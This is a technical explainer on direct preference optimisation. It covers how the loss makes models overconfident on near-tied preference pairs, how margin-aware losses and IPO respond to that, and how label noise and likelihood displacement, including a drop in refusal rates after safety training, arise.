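# DPO overconfidence on near-tied preference pairs, and whether margin-aware losses calibrate it

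## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and calibration

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label that marks one response (the winner) as better than the other (the loser). Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to imitate human judgements and then train the language model to earn high scores from it.

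A preference label records which answer is better, but not by how much. The DPO loss therefore treats a correct answer paired with nonsense the same way as two good answers that differ by a phrase. This may make the model far too confident on pairs of almost equal quality, and several research groups have proposed losses that account for the size of the difference.

Developers still use DPO. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 Think models with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. Mistral AI's recipes in *Ministral 3* (2026) end with online DPO, in which the model generates the pairs during training. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Singaporean agency HTX used online DPO with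 Mistral's help.

### Where the pairs come from

The most direct way to get a label is to ask a person which of two responses is better. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 dialogues between a human and an automated assistant. Each ends with two candidate responses and a label for the one the human preferred. The label is the same whether the choice was easy or close to a coin toss.

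In other datasets, each response is scored before pairs are formed. The scores may come from human ratings, votes, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' output. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses two such datasets. In UltraFeedback, which covers 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10 on criteria such as helpfulness and instruction-following. In SHP, a collection of answers to Reddit posts, the score is the number of positive votes minus negative votes.

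The quality gap, g, is the winner's score minus the loser's, which many papers call the margin. Suppose a judge gives two responses to one prompt 10 and 1, and two responses to another prompt 10 and 7, so the gaps are 9 and 3. Standard DPO discards the gaps and keeps only the prompt, the winner and the loser, so both pairs get the same label in training. Kim and colleagues point out that gaps within a single dataset often vary this much.

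A preference pair is near-tied when the gap between the two responses' scores is small compared with the noise in the judge's scoring. For example, a pair scored 10 and 7 is near-tied if the judge's scores for the same response vary by two or three points between runs, because a rerun could well reverse the label, but not if they vary by only half a point.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To connect quality with choice, DPO relies on a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

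P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. No finite difference gives 100%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

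Under this model a human label is a random draw. If 60% of people would choose A over B, a dataset with one label for this pair has a 40% chance of recording B as the winner. Rafailov and colleagues assume labels are generated this way. Labels made from judge scores fit the assumption less well, because once the judge has scored two responses 10 and 7, the one with 10 always wins, regardless of how people would have split.

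### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback already had, which is to earn high reward without straying far from a trusted starting point. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before DPO training. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. The goal is then to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

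E is the average over prompts x and responses y that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model and tilts it towards high reward:

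π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

That result is older than DPO, and it was of limited practical use because Z(x) is too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

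r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome term β · log Z(x) cancels. What remains, for a winner w and a loser l, is a quantity that anyone with access to the two models can compute:

d = β · [log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))].

This is the implicit margin, DPO's estimate of how much better the winner is. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the predicted preference probability, σ(d), and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(d). Developers use the same loss to fit an explicit reward model, but here the language model takes the reward model's place. The loss does not include the quality gap g.

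At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so d is 0 for every pair, every prediction is 50% and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. *MINT* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,956 pairs of emotional-support replies. Loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.34, the model ranked about 84% of those pairs correctly, and the mean implicit margin rose to roughly 1.8, for which σ(d) is 86%. The similarity between 84% and 86% doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, because the mean doesn't show how the margins are spread over clear and close pairs.

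### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The size of a quality difference, the strength of people's preference, the model's confidence and the distance the model has moved are separate quantities, though discussions of DPO often conflate them. The table gives invented but plausible values for the pair with scores of 10 and 7.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
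| Quality gap, g | The judge's two scores | 3 points |
| Preference frequency | The choices of many people | 60% choose the winner |
| Predicted preference probability, σ(d) | The trained model and the reference model | 86%, from d = 1.8 |
| Change in relative likelihood, d/β | The same two models, with β = 0.1 | 18 log units |

The preference frequency implied by a quality gap depends on how many units of Bradley-Terry reward one point on the judge's scale represents. If a point represents one unit, a gap of 3 means that 95% of people choose the winner, but if it represents a tenth of a unit, only 57% do. This conversion rate isn't fixed, so it has to be estimated from human choices or assumed.

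Rafailov and colleagues collected some evidence on how people choose between outputs of similar quality. They asked people to compare summaries written by DPO with summaries from a model trained by the reinforcement-learning method PPO. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time, and two people who saw the same pair agreed in 65% of cases. When one side came from a much weaker setting of PPO, which won only 17% of its comparisons, agreement rose to 87%. If raters judge independently and every pair in a comparison divides them in the same proportion, 65% agreement implies that a single label goes against the majority about 23% of the time, and 87% agreement implies about 7%. These figures are rough because the study groups pairs by the system that wrote them, not by the quality gap of each pair.

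The predicted probability depends only on d, but how far the model has moved to reach it also depends on β. Dividing d by β gives the change in the log of the likelihood ratio between winner and loser, measured from the reference model. One log unit is a factor of e, about 2.7, so the 18 log units in the table mean that the winner has become about 66 million times more likely relative to the loser than it was before training. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.5, the same prediction of 86% takes only 3.6 log units, a factor of about 37. More recently, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) used a β of 0.01 for both Mistral and Llama models, at which a prediction of 86% takes 180 log units.

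Numbers of that size are less absurd than they look, because a model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, the word fragments in which it writes (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). If the winner and the loser each have 300 tokens, a change of 180 log units averages 0.3 per token across all 600, or a factor of about 1.35. A smaller β lets the model move further for the same implicit margin, so two models with identical predictions may have drifted very different distances from where they began.

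σ(d) also differs from the chance that the model will write the winner rather than the loser, because the implicit margin d measures change since the reference model, which may already have strongly favored one response. Suppose the loser was 1,000 times more likely than the winner under the reference model, perhaps because the loser is shorter. People prefer the winner 60% of the time, and training reaches the margin that matches this rate exactly, d = 0.41. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's by about 58, so the loser is still about 17 times more likely. The margin also doesn't show whether the winner's own likelihood went up, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses.

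### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. For preference pairs, calibration means that among all pairs where the model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response in 70% of them. A model is overconfident if its predicted probabilities are further from 50% than the observed frequencies are.

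A calibration check for DPO must compare the model's confidence with how often the response it ranks higher is the labelled winner. That confidence is the larger of σ(d) and 1 − σ(d). Counting how often the winner won would give 100% at every confidence level, because the label defines the winner.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the distance between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances with weights in proportion to the number of predictions:

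ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

For example, a test set might have 500 held-out pairs, 50 of which fall in the confidence bin from 0.8 to 0.9. If the model's average confidence on these 50 is 0.86 but it agrees with the human label on 34 of them (68%), it is overconfident in this bin by 0.18. The bin holds a tenth of all pairs, so it adds 0.018 to the ECE.

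An average over the whole test set can hide overconfidence on near-tied pairs. Suppose another bin contains 100 pairs, all at a confidence of 0.80. Fifty are clear cases, and the labels agree with the model on all of them. The other fifty are near-tied, and the labels agree with the model on 30. The labels agree on 80 of the 100 pairs overall, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the model is 20 points overconfident on the near-tied pairs and 20 points underconfident on the clear ones. Calibration on near-tied pairs therefore has to be measured separately.

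Calibration is also distinct from accuracy in picking the right response. Doubling every implicit margin leaves the model's ranking of each pair unchanged but pushes every prediction further from one half. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, can change a classifier's confidence without changing its accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) confirms. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data. In one of Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, test error even fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the quality of its probabilities got worse. A higher benchmark score for a DPO-trained model is therefore weak evidence about its calibration.

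On paper, DPO ought to be calibrated. Its loss is the logarithmic loss, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that this loss is lowest on average when the predictions equal the true probabilities. If 60% of people prefer w to l and the training data contain many labels for that pair in those proportions, the average loss is

−0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d),

and its minimum is at σ(d) = 0.6, or d = 0.41. Most datasets, however, hold one label per pair. That is a hard label, one that treats the winner as preferred with probability 1, and Kim and colleagues note that only an infinite reward difference can satisfy it. How far a real model runs towards infinity depends on how long it trains, how flexible it is and how much it carries over from one pair to others like it.

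DPO is overconfident on near-tied pairs if σ(d) lies further from one half than the rate at which people choose the same response, and the size of the gap shows how overconfident it is. A loss that uses g improves calibration if it brings σ(d) closer to that rate. Kim and colleagues claim that their loss improves both calibration and benchmark scores, and the two claims need separate evidence.

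## Why DPO drives the margin of a near-tied pair too far

The derivative of the DPO loss, −log σ(d), with respect to the implicit margin d is

−σ(−d) = −1 / (1 + e^d).

Each gradient descent step on a pair raises d in proportion to σ(−d), which is 1 minus the predicted preference probability. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that this weight is 1/2 for every pair at the start of training. It falls to 0.1 when the prediction reaches 90%, and to 0.01 at 99%. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight a strength of DPO because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and in their experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate. But the weight depends only on the model's current prediction, not on the quality gap g. Because the weight is positive at every finite d, a larger margin always lowers the loss.

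### One pair in isolation

Suppose a developer trains on a single pair in very small steps. The margin then grows at the rate 1 / (1 + e^d). Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^d and integrating from d = 0 at time t = 0 gives

d + e^d = t + 1.

Here t measures training time. The number of training steps in one unit of t depends on the learning rate, β, and how strongly the model's parameters affect the two likelihoods. The formula treats the strength of this effect as constant.

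| Training time, t | Implicit margin, d | Predicted preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% |
| 21 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% |

These figures are the same whether the judge's scores differ by 9 points or by a tenth of a point. The prediction takes about 50 times as long to reach 95% as to reach 55%. If people split 95 to 5 on one pair and 55 to 45 on another, and both train at this speed, stopping when the first prediction correctly reaches 95% leaves the second at 95% too, instead of 55%. With more training, d keeps growing without limit, but slowly, since each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to it.

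### Sampled labels and certain labels

That calculation assumes the label always favors the same response. With many labels sampled from people, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin, as in the earlier 60% example. If people prefer response A to response B 55% of the time, the derivative of the average loss is σ(d) − 0.55, where d is the margin of A over B. This is zero at d = log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the best margin is log(p/(1 − p)) for any preference frequency p.

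Their proof also shows that the error in the predicted probability is at most the square root of half the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest achievable. For the 55–45 pair, a prediction of 90% gives an average loss of 1.09 on fresh labels, compared with 0.688 for the best possible prediction and 0.693 for the untrained model. With enough labels for every pair, DPO would therefore penalise overconfidence on near ties heavily, and a model free to set each margin would end up calibrated.

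If the labels come instead from a judge model's scores of 7.1 and 7.0, p is 1 and the derivative is σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every finite d, so no finite margin is optimal, however small the gap between the scores. A prediction close to 100% would match the recorded labels, but it is overconfident about what people would choose, or what the judge would choose if it scored both responses again.

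Most human datasets are closer to the second case than their origin suggests. If one person labels the 55–45 pair, the recorded frequency is 100% for whichever response that person chose. If a model can adjust this pair's margin without affecting any other, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing the margin in the recorded direction, even if most people prefer the other response. Extra labels help near ties most. Three people would all agree on a 55–45 pair only 26% of the time, compared with 86% for a 95–5 pair, so even three labels would usually reveal the disagreement on the near tie.

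### How beta loses its force

β is supposed to keep the model close to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that it stops doing so as preferences become certain. They start from a general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(p) − β · KL, where p is the probability that people prefer the model's response to an alternative, KL is the divergence from the reference model, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the same optimum as DPO and as reinforcement learning from human feedback, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. At that optimum, training has changed the log of the likelihood ratio between two responses by

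log(p / (1 − p)) / β.

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts this change from 2.0 log units to 0.2 for a preference of 55%, and from 46 to 4.6 for a preference of 99%. For a preference of 100%, the numerator is infinite, so the change is infinite at any β and the loser's probability falls to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that this matters most with small samples, where a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100%. A near tie with a single label is a more extreme example, because the observed preference is 100% while the correct change for a true preference of 55% is only 2.0 log units at β = 0.1.

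The same paper includes a simulation with three possible responses and three comparisons, in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every β the researchers tried. The simulation confirms the mathematics but gives little indication of how quickly a language model would reach the same result. Each step used nine comparisons, so each of the three was used about 54,000 times, whereas language-model developers usually go through a preference dataset only a few times.

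Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same optimum in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that its separate reward model protects it from this failure. With hard labels, the optimal reward difference is infinite in both methods, but developers regularise the reward model. This keeps its rewards finite, so β can still keep the language model close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

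### A finite target for every pair

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. Because p cannot exceed 1, even a certain preference justifies only a limited change. The loss for a labelled pair is

(d/β − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying by β², which does not move the minimum, gives (d − 1/2)². Every pair with a hard label therefore has the same target margin of one half. The sigmoid of one half is 62%, but reading the margin as a probability is only a convenience, because IPO does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. If d rises above one half, training brings it back down. β also matters again, because it sets the target change in log-likelihood ratio to 1/(2β), which is 5 log units at β = 0.1 and half a unit at β = 1.

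IPO thus limits the margin without using the quality gap. With one label per pair, it gives a 55–45 pair and a 95–5 pair the same target, which is somewhat too high for the first and far too low for the second. With many labels per pair, IPO distinguishes them, because the average loss is lowest at d = p − 1/2, which is 0.05 for the first and 0.45 for the second. That information comes from how often the labels disagree, so it is missing from the datasets in which DPO drives the margin to extremes.

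A uniform target can also be too small for some pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that for the trained model to rank every winner first, IPO's constant margin must be large enough to overcome any preference the reference model has for the loser. At β = 0.1, reaching the target multiplies the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's by about 148. In the earlier example, where the loser starts out 1,000 times more likely than the winner, it would still be almost 7 times more likely afterwards.

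Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with IPO on the UltraFeedback data. On MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades chat answers from 1 to 10, the IPO model scored 6.50, the DPO model 7.40, and the model before preference training 6.84. This one comparison suggests that keeping margins finite isn't enough to produce a good model, though it doesn't show which model was better calibrated.

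### Beta magnifies calibrated preferences too

A model can be perfectly calibrated on a near-tied pair and still behave very differently from the reference model. At the correct margin of 0.2, the predicted preference for the 55–45 pair is 55% whatever the value of β, but the change in behaviour depends on β. At β = 0.1, the log-likelihood ratio changes by 2.0, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 7.4. If the reference model wrote the two responses equally often, the trained model writes A in 88% of the cases where it writes either. The odds change by a factor of only 1.5 at β = 0.5, and by a factor of about 520 million at β = 0.01.

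*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for the variety of a model's outputs. Models and people differ in how much their answers concentrate on a few options. Some of that difference comes from fitting errors, which more data can reduce under suitable conditions. The rest comes from the objective and can remain even with unlimited data. The paper does not establish that the objective makes models more concentrated than people, since that depends on the rewards, the reference model and the human answers used for comparison. For near ties, the distinction means a loss with better labels can correct an overconfident prediction, but if the prediction is already right and the model still almost never writes B, the developer has to change β.

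### What restrains the margin in practice

The simplest limit on the margin is that training stops. The emotional-support model in *MINT* finished with a mean margin of about 1.8, which an isolated pair would reach at around t = 7. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses DPO to update a model's factual knowledge, the danger to what the model already knows comes from training far past the optimum, not from the shape of the loss. But early stopping applies to all pairs at once, and clear pairs need much longer than near ties to reach the right prediction.

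Real pairs also share parameters, which can slow the growth of the margin for near-tied pairs in particular. Suppose 100 near-tied pairs all contrast a slightly warmer response with a slightly more formal one, and the warmer one wins 55 of them. If the model can adjust only its general preference for warmth, it fits a single margin to all 100 pairs. The labels mostly cancel out, and the margin settles at 0.2, just as it would with 100 labels for one pair. At the start, the average derivative is 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, a tenth of its size when the labels all agree, so the margin grows about ten times more slowly.

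*Less is More* (2025) found a pattern like this in experiments. It measured margins with a separate reward model and with a lightly trained DPO model, and many pairs in common preference datasets had margins close to zero. During training, loss fell and margins grew more slowly on these pairs than on pairs with large margins. This goes against the simplest account of DPO, in which all margins grow at the same speed. Slower growth does not show that the margins are calibrated, though, because a near-tied pair needs only a tenth of the margin appropriate for a pair on which 88% of people agree.

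Contradictory labels do not always keep the margin moderate. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) studies data in which groups of people disagree and notes that opposite labels for the same pair can offset each other in the loss. In its experiments, DPO still increased the margins on examples that followed the majority, while the margins on minority examples stayed negative and kept falling. Whether these margins overstate the majority's share depends on how large that share was.

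Shared parameters restrain the margins less if the model can tell the pairs apart. In the example above, it could learn something specific about each of the 45 exceptions and fit all 100 labels. Language models have the capacity to do this, since they have billions of parameters and often train on only thousands of pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simplifies DPO by assuming that margins change in proportion to the parameters, an approximation that suits small changes. DPO then becomes ordinary logistic regression with every margin starting at zero. Under a standard assumption for logistic regression, the direction of the parameter change converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a change of a given size. If that direction raises every training margin, moving further along it keeps reducing the loss, so all the margins grow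 without limit, including those of near-tied pairs.

### Finite data and limited models

Recent theory gives guarantees for DPO with finite data, but mostly by assuming that margins cannot be infinite. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss of a model trained on a finite sample, and part of their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. They restrict the model's scores to a fixed range, which caps the margin. They also assume that no preference is completely certain, and list relaxing this as future work. Their result therefore covers single labels sampled from people, but not labels from a judge that always picks the response it scores higher. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) likewise assumes that likelihood ratios are finite and that some model attains the lowest training loss. An unrestricted model that fits every hard label would violate the second assumption.

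Near ties also take the most data to learn correctly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that how efficiently a model learns from comparisons depends on the size of the pairwise margins and how well the comparisons connect the responses. For one pair on its own, estimating a 55% preference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 labels.

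More data solves the problem only if the model can represent the preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that DPO finds the optimal model when data are unlimited and both the true reward and the optimal model can be represented. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that otherwise DPO may find only the closest available fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

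In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has only one adjustable parameter, which raises the first response's likelihood and lowers the second's by the same factor relative to the third. Nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. Their rewards differ by 1, so DPO fits a margin of 1 between them. Because the parameter moves the second response equally far in the opposite direction, the margin of the first over the second must be 2. DPO therefore predicts that people prefer the first to the second 88% of the time, when they actually do so 27% of the time. If the first two responses were exactly tied, with rewards of 2 each, the fit would be the same and DPO would still predict 88% instead of 50%. This error arises without label noise or a shortage of data. The analysis by Gopalan and colleagues concerns large β, where the model stays near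 the reference, and a language model is far more flexible than one parameter. But a near-tied pair that seldom appears in the data may still get most of its margin from other pairs.

The mix of data can matter in the same way when people disagree. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's preference between the other two.

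DPO gives each response a single score, which restricts even a model of unlimited size. For any three responses, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Wills and colleagues prove that when real preferences break this rule, no increase in model size removes the resulting error. Preferences can break the rule without being circular. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 55% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time, perhaps because small flaws are easy to overlook individually but obvious together. With unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, DPO's best fit predicts 66% for each near-tied pair, which is 11 points too high, and 79% for the clear pair, which is 11 points too low.

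## What happens to the likelihood of each response

The DPO loss depends only on how much the winner's log-likelihood changes relative to the loser's. A relative gain of 18 log units may mean that the winner rose by 9 and the loser fell by 9, or that the winner fell by 20 and the loser by 38. Training on a near-tied pair can therefore make a mediocre answer more likely, and sometimes makes the labelled winner less likely.

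A single training step shows when the winner rises and when it falls. Let u be the gradient of the winner's log-likelihood, the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let v be the same for the loser. DPO moves the parameters in the direction u − v. For a small step on one pair, and up to a common positive factor,

- the winner's log-likelihood changes by |u|² − u·v,
- the loser's changes by u·v − |v|²,
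- the difference between them changes by |u − v|².

The last quantity is never negative, so the margin grows. But the winner falls whenever u·v is larger than |u|². For example, if |u|² = 1, |v|² = 4 and u·v = 1.5, the winner falls by 0.5 and the loser falls by 2.5, so the margin grows by 2. Because u·v cannot exceed |u| · |v|, the winner can fall in this way only if the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's.

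If a model had a separate adjustable score for every response, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's by the same amount would always increase the winner's likelihood. Its log-likelihood would change in proportion to 1 − p + q, which is positive, where p and q are the probabilities of the winner and loser. In a language model, the same parameters produce both responses, so lowering the loser's likelihood can also lower the winner's.

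### Marginal winners gain like excellent ones

Every pair starts with the same weight. Other things being equal, the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one therefore rises as fast at first when the preferred response is barely better as when it is excellent and the rejected one is nonsense.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive a condition for a response to become more likely, ignoring the influence of similar responses on one another. A gradient step raises a response's likelihood if its win rate in the data exceeds the win rate the model predicts for it. A response that appears only once, as a winner, has a recorded win rate of 100%, so its likelihood keeps rising even if it is only slightly better than the response it beat.

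Neither win rate measures absolute quality. Suppose a judge scores four responses to one prompt at 10, 9, 6 and 5, and the developer pairs the 10 with the 9 and the 6 with the 5. DPO then pushes the likelihood of the 6 up and the likelihood of the 9 down. No pair compares the 6 with the 9, so the data doesn't directly correct this mistake.

### Near ties are the pairs most often labelled backwards

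The response that gains likelihood is sometimes the worse one, because the judge can misrank the pair. Suppose a judge scores two responses with independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2, so if the true gap between the responses is g, the judge prefers the worse one with probability Φ(−g/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

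| True quality gap | Chance of a reversed label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |

Reversing the label on a near tie does little harm to quality, and labeling it correctly helps little, because the two responses are almost equally good. When the true gap is 0.5 points, the response that the label favors is better by only 0.14 points on average, counting reversed labels. When the gap is 3 points, the average is 2.9 points, about twenty times as much, yet DPO initially gives both pairs the same weight.

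A developer sees only the recorded gap, which is a less reliable guide to the true gap than the table suggests. Large recorded gaps partly result from errors that happened to widen them. If true gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, a recorded gap of 0.5 has the wrong sign 39% of the time, and a recorded gap of 3 about 4% of the time.

It is harder to establish how often real labels are wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored every response in five public preference datasets with a separate reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the labelled winner got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The scores contradicted fewer labels in the fifth, a collection of code samples, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are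 easy to spot. A brief check with a second reward model led to similar conclusions.

The labels and the reward model disagree on the remaining 20 to 30% of pairs, and we can't tell from a disagreement alone which is wrong. If each independently errs on 15% of pairs, they will disagree on about 25%. Some disagreements involve no error, since two people who independently judge a pair that splits raters 55–45 will differ almost half the time.

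Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the contradictions come from arbitrary choices between near-identical responses, but their data only partly support this. In HelpSteer, the differences between the reward model's two scores cluster around zero, while in TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback they spread much more widely. If near ties explained most of the contradictions, HelpSteer should have noticeably more of them, but its agreement rate falls in the same range as the other three. Training on a smaller mixture without the contradictory pairs produced better benchmark scores. However, Djuhera and colleagues also selected that mixture for prompt quality and task type, so the improvement doesn't measure the harm done by wrong labels.

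### Likelihood displacement

Training may not make the winner more likely, even when the label is correct. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the winners' average log-likelihood. It uses the term in the same way for a single pair. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the winner and loser lose goes to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

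Their explanation starts with how a language model predicts the next token. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the larger its inner product with the hidden embedding, the more likely the token. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

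An invented one-dimensional example shows how training can raise the score of the opposite answer. Suppose the dimension measures how negative a word is, and "Never" has a value of 3, "No" has 2 and "Yes" has −2. Training for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by 2 − 3 = −1, towards less negative words. The score of "Never" then falls by 3 and the score of "No" by only 2, so "No" gains on "Never" as the loss requires. The score of "Yes" rises by 2.

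Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token expressing agreement or disagreement. After fine-tuning each model on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated the procedure ten times with different prompts. The table gives the winner's average probability before training and at its lowest point.

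| Model | Trained preference | Winner's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
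| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

The size of the fall in a response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's "Yes" almost vanished, but the notable gains went to the same word capitalized differently or preceded by a space. "Sure" fell less, but probability moved to "No" and "Never". The researchers got similar results when they skipped the fine-tuning stage and when they replaced DPO with IPO, whose target margin is finite. Displacement therefore does not require the margin to grow without bound.

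### From single tokens to whole responses

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every token of the winner to get a vector H, do the same for the loser to get K, and compute

CHES = H·K − |H|².

A higher CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score predicts a larger fall in the winner's likelihood. The score has the same form as the condition u·v > |u|², with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Two identical responses score zero, so the riskiest pairs are not those with the closest wording. In high-scoring pairs, the loser is often longer than the winner. The embeddings of different responses usually have positive inner products (over 99% do for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the loser tends to raise the score.

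To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each set separately. The winners' likelihood rose in the low-scoring sets and fell in the high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. Pal and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2024, when they introduced DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that supports the winner's own likelihood. They attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes to the text turn one response into the other. When Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback by edit distance instead, the winners' likelihood increased in almost every set, and the few decreases were minor. This result is evidence against edit distance as a general predictor of displacement, but it does not show whether DPO-Positive works.

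The most serious case concerned safety training. The researchers had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the only purpose of the training was to make the models refuse.

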